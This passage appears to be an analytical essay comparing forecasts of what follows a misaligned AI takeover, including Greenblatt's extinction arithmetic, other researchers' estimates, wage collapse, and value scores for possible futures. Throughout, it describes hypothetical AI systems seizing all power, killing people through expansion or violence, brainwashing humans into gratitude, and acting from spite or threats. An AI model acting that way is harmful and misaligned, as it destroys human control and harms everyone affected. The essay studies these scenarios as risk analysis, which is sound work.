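The resource figure is also an expected value, so an AI share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI takes everything, or a certainty that it takes a fifth and leaves humans with most of what they have. Some of the comparisons are with institutions that people benefit from, such as governments. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and notes that AI control could increase what humanity achieves. His work somewhat supports the idea that AI control is much more likely than extinction, but it doesn't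 show how likely people are to end up with almost nothing.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers what happens after misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if AIs change them into very different people against their will.

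He starts with the danger from the AIs' industrial growth. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from concern or because someone else would reward them. But he sees a 20% chance that such a motive is not enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another or never get around to acting on it. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is therefore

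0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

Greenblatt then allows a 30% chance that the AIs care much more than this, giving human survival more than a thousandth of their total concern. That lowers the risk that their motive is too weak from 20% to about 15%, so the result becomes 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He chose the 15% by judgement rather than deriving it.

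Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might come to want something specific from them that amounts to killing them. A takeover could also be violent, especially if the AIs were only slightly stronger than humanity.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Large loss of life | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance | 15% chance |
| AIs that want to kill or remake people | 8% chance | 4% chance |
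| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average | 5% chance |

The extinction risks add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds 26% (0.75 × 0.35) to expected deaths. The total is about 50% of everyone alive.

In a separate online discussion, Greenblatt put the chance of a misaligned takeover at around 40%, which he considered much higher than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to believe. Multiplying his figures gives:

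- **Takeover and extinction:** 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%
- **Takeover without extinction:** 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%
- **No takeover:** 60%

This calculation combines two separate statements and is not Greenblatt's own forecast. The 30% is not the chance that humanity gets through a takeover unharmed, because he expects an average of 35% of people to die in these cases, or about 2.8 billion out of 8 billion. His figures also don't cover how well the survivors would live.

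### Other views of what follows a takeover

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people closer to 50% than to 99%. Greenblatt's 50% is a different measure, the average share of people who die. If there were a 50% chance that 3 billion of 8 billion people died, and nobody died otherwise, that average would be only 19%.

In September 2026, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). This doesn't show whether he has changed his mind about how many people would die in an AI takeover.

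A reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted much of his reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%. Most of that came from possible dealings with aliens. The reader put only about 1% on AIs picking up such concern in training, because developers would have to get a great deal right to give an AI real concern for humans. If they managed that, the reader argued, the AI probably would not take over.

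An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose training has an even chance of going well. If it goes well, 95% of AIs care slightly about people and 10% take over. If it goes badly, 20% care slightly and 70% take over. Overall, about 58% of AIs care slightly and 40% take over, but only 29% of those that take over care slightly. Greenblatt's 85% is meant to apply after a takeover, so in principle it already allows for this. But anyone who bases such a figure on how considerate AI systems seem in general will probably set it too high.

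Levin compares the possible outcomes with those of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the deadly ones kill everyone on board. In his view, a superintelligence would similarly be either restrained enough to kill few people or dangerous enough to kill everyone, and few would fall in between. He gives these probabilities:

- **29%:** extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions
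- **8%:** AI kills between 1% and 99% of people
- **63%:** AI kills fewer than 1%

He adds that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He seems to get this by counting only the first two groups as takeovers and assuming that half of people die in the second: (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 = 0.89. If so, he does not count an outcome as a takeover if it kills hardly anyone. His first group also combines extinction with captivity, so readers cannot tell from his figures how likely people are to survive with little.

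Soares gives no probability. He thinks it unlikely that AIs would confine humanity to the solar system with limited technology, and every plausible future he sees involves something he would call death. He and Greenblatt differ partly because Soares does not count it as survival if an AI replaces people with an improved version. Yudkowsky is more certain. According to another commenter on Soares's essay, he has said on podcasts that superintelligent AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

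### Losing most resources without a takeover

The 60% of futures without a takeover are not all good. If AIs end up with nearly everything through honest trade, Greenblatt does not count that as a takeover. He agrees that humans could lose power this way, but he does not think it is likely enough to change how he describes the risk.

Another participant in the same discussion disagreed strongly, putting extinction at 15–30% and expecting about 90% of the remaining futures to end in permanent disempowerment, or 63–77% overall. This person would count a future as a success only if individual people each ended up with at least a star or the equivalent in computing power. A rich and democratic humanity that owned only Earth would not meet that standard. Much of the gap between this estimate and Greenblatt's therefore comes from different views of how much humanity should get.

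A third participant thought middle outcomes were unlikely because they would require AIs that cared enough to spare people but not enough to respect their wishes for long lives or a share of space. This person expected either extinction or something close to utopia, and would not regret an outcome in which humans flourished on 10% of the galaxy. This objection, like the similar one to Nesov's thesis, is weaker if sparing people takes very few resources.

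Writing for Epoch AI, Barnett estimated that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. If that has not happened by 2045, his figures imply a 50% chance that it will in the following 80 years. His estimates already account for regulation that protects human workers and for customers who prefer them.

These are not the odds of poverty, because people could still live on other income. The chance that wages collapse and leave most people poor is

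(chance that wages collapse) × (chance that other income then fails)

Barnett gives no number for the second part. If it were 10%, the chance of widespread poverty from this cause before 2125 would be about 7%, and if it were 50%, the chance would be about 33%. His odds can't simply be added to the 30% for takeover without extinction, because both could happen, with wages collapsing before AIs took over.

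### What each number is conditional on

"Nothing further" below means that the estimate covers all the ways the future could go, including those in which nobody builds very advanced AI.

| Source | Estimate | Outcome | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Median 10%, mean 18% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Nothing further |
| IDM, on the forecasting tournament | About 3% | Extinction this century | Nothing further |
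| Freitas-Groff | About 0.03–4% | Extinction by 2070 | Superhuman AI exists |
| Freitas-Groff | About 16–26% | AI control of present human resources | Superhuman AI exists |
| Greenblatt | About 40% | Misaligned takeover | Nothing further |
| Greenblatt | About 25% | Extinction | Misaligned takeover |
| Greenblatt | About 50% of people | Expected deaths | Misaligned takeover |
| Arithmetic from Greenblatt's figures | 30% | Takeover without extinction | Nothing further |
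| Christiano | About 50% | Billions of deaths | AI takeover |
| Reader of Greenblatt's notes | At most 10–15% | AIs care slightly about people | Misaligned takeover |
| Levin | 29% | Extinction or a tiny captive remnant | Nothing further |
| Levin | About 89% of people | Expected deaths | AI takeover |
| Yudkowsky | Nearly certain | Everyone dies | Superintelligent AI |
| Participant in Greenblatt's discussion | 63–77% | Permanent disempowerment without extinction | Nothing further |
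| Barnett | 1 in 3 by 2045, 2 in 3 by 2125 | Wages below subsistence | Nothing further |

### Which input matters most

Changing Greenblatt's inputs one at a time shows where the disagreement matters. He believes that powerful AIs with no motive to spare humans would kill everyone. Suppose also that when a motive exists but is not enough, many people die but some survive. Industrial growth then causes extinction only if the AIs have no motive, which has a 15% chance, the same figure he gives for extinction through industry. The chance that humanity survives all three dangers is

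0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 78%

Extinction is therefore 22% likely, slightly below his rounded figure. The other rows change one assumption each.

| Change | Extinction, given takeover | Extinction overall | Takeover with survivors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 9% | 31% |
| Chance of a small motive is 50%, not 85% | 54% | 22% | 18% |
| Chance of a small motive is 15%, not 85% | 86% | 35% | 5% |
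| A motive is too weak in 20% of cases, and everyone then dies | 38% | 15% | 25% |
| Takeover itself causes extinction in 20% of cases, not 5% | 35% | 14% | 26% |
| AIs want to kill everyone in 16% of cases, not 4% | 32% | 13% | 27% |
| Chance of takeover is 20%, not 40% | 22% | 4% | 16% |
| Chance of takeover is 80%, not 40% | 22% | 18% | 62% |

Whether people survive a takeover depends mostly on the chance that AIs have a small motive to spare them. If that chance is the reader's 15% instead of Greenblatt's 85%, extinction is almost four times as likely, and there is almost no chance that people survive with little. Quadrupling the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction has a much smaller effect. These probabilities assume a takeover happens, so the overall chance of either outcome also depends on how likely a takeover is.

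Nobody has measured the most important input, because no AI has ever taken over and tests of present systems cannot detect motives as weak as the ones in dispute. The calculation makes Greenblatt's reasoning easier to check, but combining his guesses cannot make them more reliable. Such guesses can also change quickly. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%. When asked why it was so high, the commenter said it felt more like a third that day, and later lowered it to about 20%.

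## How do they compare with a good future and with extinction?

Whether survival with little is closer to a good future or to extinction depends mainly on whose welfare counts. For people alive now, a comfortable life on a tiny share of resources may be almost as good as the best future humanity could hope for. But someone who gives equal weight to everyone who could ever live may consider this outcome almost as bad as extinction.

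### Scoring four futures

Suppose humanity has four possible futures:

- **Flourishing:** people settle the cosmic endowment and live extremely well.
- **Comfort:** people keep only Earth and live nearly as well, but AI systems make every important decision for them.
- **Subsistence:** AI systems leave people alone on poor land, where they govern themselves but barely get enough to eat.
- **Extinction:** everyone dies soon.

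To score these futures, we assume that Earth supports 8 billion people at a time for a billion years in both comfort and subsistence. In the flourishing future, people settle one in 400 of the 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach, creating 10¹⁸ settlements as large as Earth's. A year of life is worth 100 points in flourishing, 90 in comfort and 10 in subsistence, where zero means a life no better than no life at all. For self-government, flourishing scores 100, subsistence 60 and comfort 0. All these numbers are invented, and the scores exclude the welfare of AI systems for now.

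The first column of scores adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, with flourishing set to 100. The next adds up only the welfare of people alive now, on the assumption that they live equally long in every future except extinction. The last averages their welfare and their self-government.

| | Everyone who will ever live | People alive now | Welfare and self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
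| **Flourishing** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Comfort** | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 90 | 45 |
| **Subsistence** | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10 | 35 |
| **Extinction** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three views rank the futures in the same order, but they differ on how much better one is than another. This matters when a choice involves risk. Suppose people can either have comfort for certain or gamble on flourishing, with extinction if they lose. Someone who counts only people alive now should gamble only if the chance of winning is above 90%. On the view that includes self-government, a 45% chance is enough. Someone who adds up all future welfare should accept a chance of one in a billion billion.

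Subsistence moves above comfort in the ranking if self-government makes up more than about 57% of the score, because in this example the poor run their own affairs and the comfortable do not.

The one-in-a-billion-billion gamble would almost certainly kill everyone, so many people will see it as a reason to doubt the view that recommends it. A less extreme view might treat every tenfold increase in population as an equal improvement. Going from one person to 8 billion takes about 10 such steps, and filling 10¹⁸ settlements takes another 18. On this view, comfort would be worth about a third as much as flourishing.

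### Do people who may never exist count?

The argument for counting future people relies on how many there could be. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, one side imagines people who find it absurd to prefer helping today's world to reducing the risk of extinction. They say that even a small and uncertain reduction in that risk would benefit so many more people that anyone who ignores it must value a person today more than 10,000 times as highly as a future one. They concede that most people now alive do act this way.

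The usual reply is that people who never exist don't miss out on anything. On this view, if AI kills everyone, it harms the 8 billion people who die but not the people who would have been born later. A comfortable humanity that keeps only Earth has therefore lost very little.

The two views also have very different implications for how fast to build advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would let the survivors live for centuries, someone who counts only present people should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who counts all future people could accept a delay of centuries for a far smaller reduction in risk.

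Nesov, who would wait even a thousand years, suspects that few people really want to hurry for the sake of those now alive. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that anyone so keen to save them should also be interested in cryonics, which means freezing bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later, and hardly anyone is. This is weak evidence about what people value, because they may just doubt that cryonics works. One reader said he had turned cryonics down partly because he expected a restored brain to produce someone like him, whose experiences would not be his own.

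Even for people alive now, comfort falls far short of flourishing if they want to live for trillions of years or grow into vastly larger minds, because that would take more matter than one planet has. But a few thousand healthy years would satisfy many people, and Earth has enough resources for that. In a discussion of how well the future might go, one participant expected their own selfish desires to be satisfied "almost immediately" and wanted the rest of the universe to go to other minds.

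### Seven grades of future

Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger sort futures into seven grades by what happens throughout the part of the universe that Earth's civilisation could reach. The last column below applies their grades to a future in which people live comfortably on Earth and AI systems use everything else.

| Grade | Meaning | What the AIs' lives would have to be like |
|---|---|---|
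| **Strong utopia** | At least 95% of all possible value | Close to the best that any mind could have |
| **Weak utopia** | More than 5% is lost, but the result is at least as good as glorious human civilisations everywhere | Superb |
| **Pretty good** | At least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | Fairly good |
| **Conscious meh** | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | Slightly good or neutral |
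| **Unconscious meh** | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | The AIs feel nothing |
| **Weak dystopia** | Worse than an empty universe | Bad |
| **Strong dystopia** | About as bad as physically possible | As bad as a life can be |

Human comfort barely affects a future's grade. If the AIs feel nothing, the future gets the grade "unconscious meh" whether 8 billion people are living well on Earth or have all died.

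Soares expects misaligned AI to turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland". But he also guesses that if people somehow never built superintelligence, they would have only a 20% chance of keeping control of this part of the universe, with a 50% chance that aliens would overpower them and a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens would. He calls such figures unstable and off-the-cuff, and this guess depends on expansionist aliens existing. If he is right, giving up superintelligence forever would also usually leave humans with little.

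### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) classes both extinction and misaligned AI takeover as "roughly zero-value futures". He argues that preventing them is not enough, because people could avoid both and still end up with a future far worse than the best one available. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, published by his research organisation Forethought, also argues that a surviving humanity will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could.

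MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as

value = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is how good the future would be on average if that loss were avoided. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10 points out of 100, the expected value is 8 points. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to only 10, while doubling Flourishing would raise it to 16. This is why *Introducing Better Futures* argues that more is at stake in Flourishing than in Surviving, although it says Flourishing is probably harder to influence.

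This formula uses "surviving" in a sense that readers would not expect when they hear that AI safety work is about survival. If only total value matters and the AIs' civilisation is worthless, a future in which every person lives comfortably on Earth counts as a failure to survive.

Human control does not guarantee a good future either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the claim that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, and that people are unlikely to reach one without a serious effort. They could still succeed by aiming for such a future, just as engineers build aeroplanes even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. On the view that adds up all welfare, if a humanity in control of the cosmic endowment achieved only a tenth of what it could, its future would still score about 10¹⁷ times as high as comfort.

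For a person alive now, however, surviving a failure of alignment and living for centuries in good health would be much closer to a good future than to extinction. This contradicts a common belief, described in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that the arrival of superintelligence is effectively all-or-nothing and that everything depends on whether developers align it.

### Could the AIs' own lives make up for it?

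The scores so far ignore the AI systems that would use nearly all resources. If these AIs can have good or bad lives, their welfare could easily outweigh that of the people left on Earth. If they got 1% as much welfare from the cosmic endowment as flourishing humans would, comfort, subsistence and extinction would all score about 1 for total welfare, compared with 100 for human flourishing. If the AIs got twice as much welfare as flourishing humans would, all three would score about 200. If the AIs suffered a tenth as much as humans would have flourished, all three would score about −10.

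In each case, whether humans live or die changes the total by less than a millionth of a billionth of a point. Someone who holds this view consistently should worry much more about what the AIs experience than about whether they leave people a planet. That would be little comfort to people alive now, since it would not improve their own lives.

Soares believes that machines can be people, wants humans to treat digital people with the same respect as biological ones, and hopes that the two will explore the galaxies together. But he expects misaligned AI to make endless copies of something pointless, with nobody there to enjoy it.

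Others find that picture unrealistic. According to one participant in the discussion of Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton seem to believe that humans and AIs will probably want different things. Humans would prefer to get their way, but on this view they should not make huge sacrifices or keep AIs as slaves forever to ensure it. The view also holds that people today benefit from similar changes, when their ancestors' values gave way to new ones, and that a universe full of AI-built civilisations is unlikely to be sterile.

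*An even deeper atheism* questions whether human control is what makes a future worthwhile. Yudkowsky has said that a future worth anything must be guided by human values. The essay asks whether different people, given enormous power and time to reflect, would want the same things, and suggests that a future controlled by a human like Stalin might be bad too. If so, the values of whoever is in control matter more than their species.

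None of this shows that AIs would live well. Nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences, and an AI could be extremely good at reaching its goals without caring whether any mind enjoys itself. It might fill a galaxy with workers designed only for output. A future without human control could therefore be anything from wonderful to terrible, depending on the AIs' welfare, and we can't tell which from the share of resources humans keep.

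Partiality could also work against humans. Another participant in the same discussion loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but saw nothing wrong with a future without chickens and would not trade one happy human for any number of happy chickens. An AI might likewise sincerely wish humans well and still see nothing wrong with a future without them.

### Death and loss of control in public warnings

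Christiano disagrees with people who say that misaligned AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but he does not find his own view much less frightening. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he called a 50% chance that it kills everyone "practically as alarming" as 95%. When another participant said that 95% should be almost twice as alarming, Christiano replied that losing all control with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing all control with a 90% chance of dying.

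His answer implies how bad he considers the loss of control. Let c be the alarm caused by losing control and d the alarm caused by certain death. If the two simply add up,

(c + 0.5d) ÷ (c + 0.9d) = 0.7

This gives c ≈ 0.43d, so losing control would be a little less than half as alarming as dying. If only death mattered, the ratio would be about 56% instead of 70%. Christiano offered the figure in passing and would probably not defend its exact value. He added that even a ratio of 50% would matter much less than whether people believed any of this could happen.

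The other participant also worried that readers might conclude that the remaining 50% consists of small utopias, because Christiano had explained survival partly by AIs that care very slightly about people. Readers might then prefer that risk to a long pause in which they would probably die of old age. Christiano answered that he had explicitly mentioned the loss of control. A third person thought that a 50% risk might motivate people more than a 90% one, because they would see a better chance of changing the result.

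A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that public warnings should distinguish death from the loss of the cosmic endowment. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If someone who mainly cares about the galaxies tells them they will die when that is not the likely result, the warning misleads them into working for a cause they might not share. Similarly, the commenter said, climate activists should not claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

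Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, because he does expect people to die. He agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that AIs would confine it to the solar system with primitive technology. He also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families. He conceded that many say so when asked, but guessed that they would change their minds if they thought about it more. That guess is hard to test, and until somebody tests it, the commenter's request seems reasonable, because anyone deciding how much risk to accept from AI needs to know whether a warning means that they would die or that humanity would lose the resources beyond the solar system.

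### Is a powerless but comfortable life a good one?

Millidge accepts that disempowerment would be very bad for humanity as a whole, but doubts it would make much difference to most individuals, who already have little influence. Parents shape their children's beliefs only moderately, and their grandchildren's even less. Nobody can reliably pass on their values, and today's values differ dramatically from those of a century ago. Even a president or a billionaire can steer only a small part of what happens. Yet most people are reasonably happy and find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies, and hardly any want to control the universe.

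Millidge is probably right that many people would not miss influence they never had. But someone who cannot decide an election alone still belongs to the group that decides it together. If AIs made every decision, the whole group would lose its influence, and people could no longer correct a mistake they all recognised, such as a harmful law.

Living at another's mercy may also be a harm in itself. Some philosophers think so because they count the mere ability to interfere as domination. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes, but could change his mind tomorrow. On this view the slave is unfree even if the master never changes his mind, and so would be people who live well only because AIs allow it.

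Part of this harm is risk. If there were a 1% chance each century that the AIs stopped being generous, people would have about a 90% chance of keeping their comfort for a thousand years, but only a 37% chance for ten thousand. Someone who expects to live to 90 might accept those odds, but people who expect to live for millennia, or who care about distant descendants, have much more reason to want a guarantee.

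The rest of the harm would remain even if the AIs could never change their minds. How much it matters depends partly on whether powerlessness is bad in itself or only the lack of something good. The example above gave comfort a self-government score of 0. If complete subjection scored −100, comfort would average −5 and rank below extinction. Few people would accept that ranking. Most of those who have lived under absolute rulers have wanted to go on living, which suggests that subjection removes only some of the value of a comfortable life.

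AIs could also make people content with their position. In an online discussion of what might happen if a single person controlled superintelligence, one participant imagined a luxurious world without death in which the ruler had brainwashed everyone into feeling grateful. The participant considered this far from ideal but still vastly better than the present, with all its death and suffering. Such a world would score extremely well on any measure based only on how people feel. Anyone who still objects to it must value something besides comfort, such as the ability to form their own opinion of the ruler.

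A tiny resource share does not require this much control. If AIs kept the rest of the universe but let people on Earth govern themselves, the comfort scenario could score 60 for self-government, the same as subsistence, which would raise its average from 45 to 75. On this view, people would gain far more from running their own planet than from raising their welfare from 90 to 100.

### When would survival be worse than extinction?

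A few philosophers think human extinction would be better than survival. On this view, extinction would be better than even the flourishing future. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, calls this position antinatalism and follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in treating it as a minority view.

Most people would prefer extinction only if the survivors' lives were bad enough. Subsistence scored 10 points a year in the example because hungry people can still love their children and enjoy a joke. If constant hunger and illness lowered that score to −10, extinction would rank higher on both views that count only welfare. If AIs kept people alive that way for a billion years, the total harm would be far greater than that of a brief famine. On the view that also counts self-government, the same community would still score 25, because running its own affairs would outweigh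 its misery. That is a good reason not to let outsiders who value independence decide whether other people's lives are worth living.

Poverty is worse when it is permanent. A poor family today can hope that its children will do better, and many have. If AIs held all the resources and never gave any back, parents would know that their children and grandchildren would live exactly as they did.

Deliberate cruelty would be worse than neglect. The participant who worried about Christiano's message asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its concern to the wishes of weak creatures couldn't also have other faintly human desires, such as to enjoy its enemies' suffering or to exercise arbitrary power. This person thought they might, for purely selfish reasons, prefer an AI that killed everyone.

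Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for people that they would hate, but he thought spite was much less likely in AIs than in humans, because it would rarely help an AI during training. If an AI made threats, he expected it to do so as a means to an end. The other participant suggested that spite could still arise if developers trained AIs to compete with one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice. Neither had evidence from an AI able to act on such wishes.

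Even a fairly small chance of deliberate torment could outweigh the benefits of comfort. Suppose a year of comfort is worth 90 points and a year of torment −1,000. If survivors face more than about an 8% chance of torment, their expected welfare is below zero. Uploads would be especially vulnerable, because whoever ran them could keep them from dying. People who could end their own lives would have much less to fear from surviving, but they would have that choice only if the AIs allowed it.
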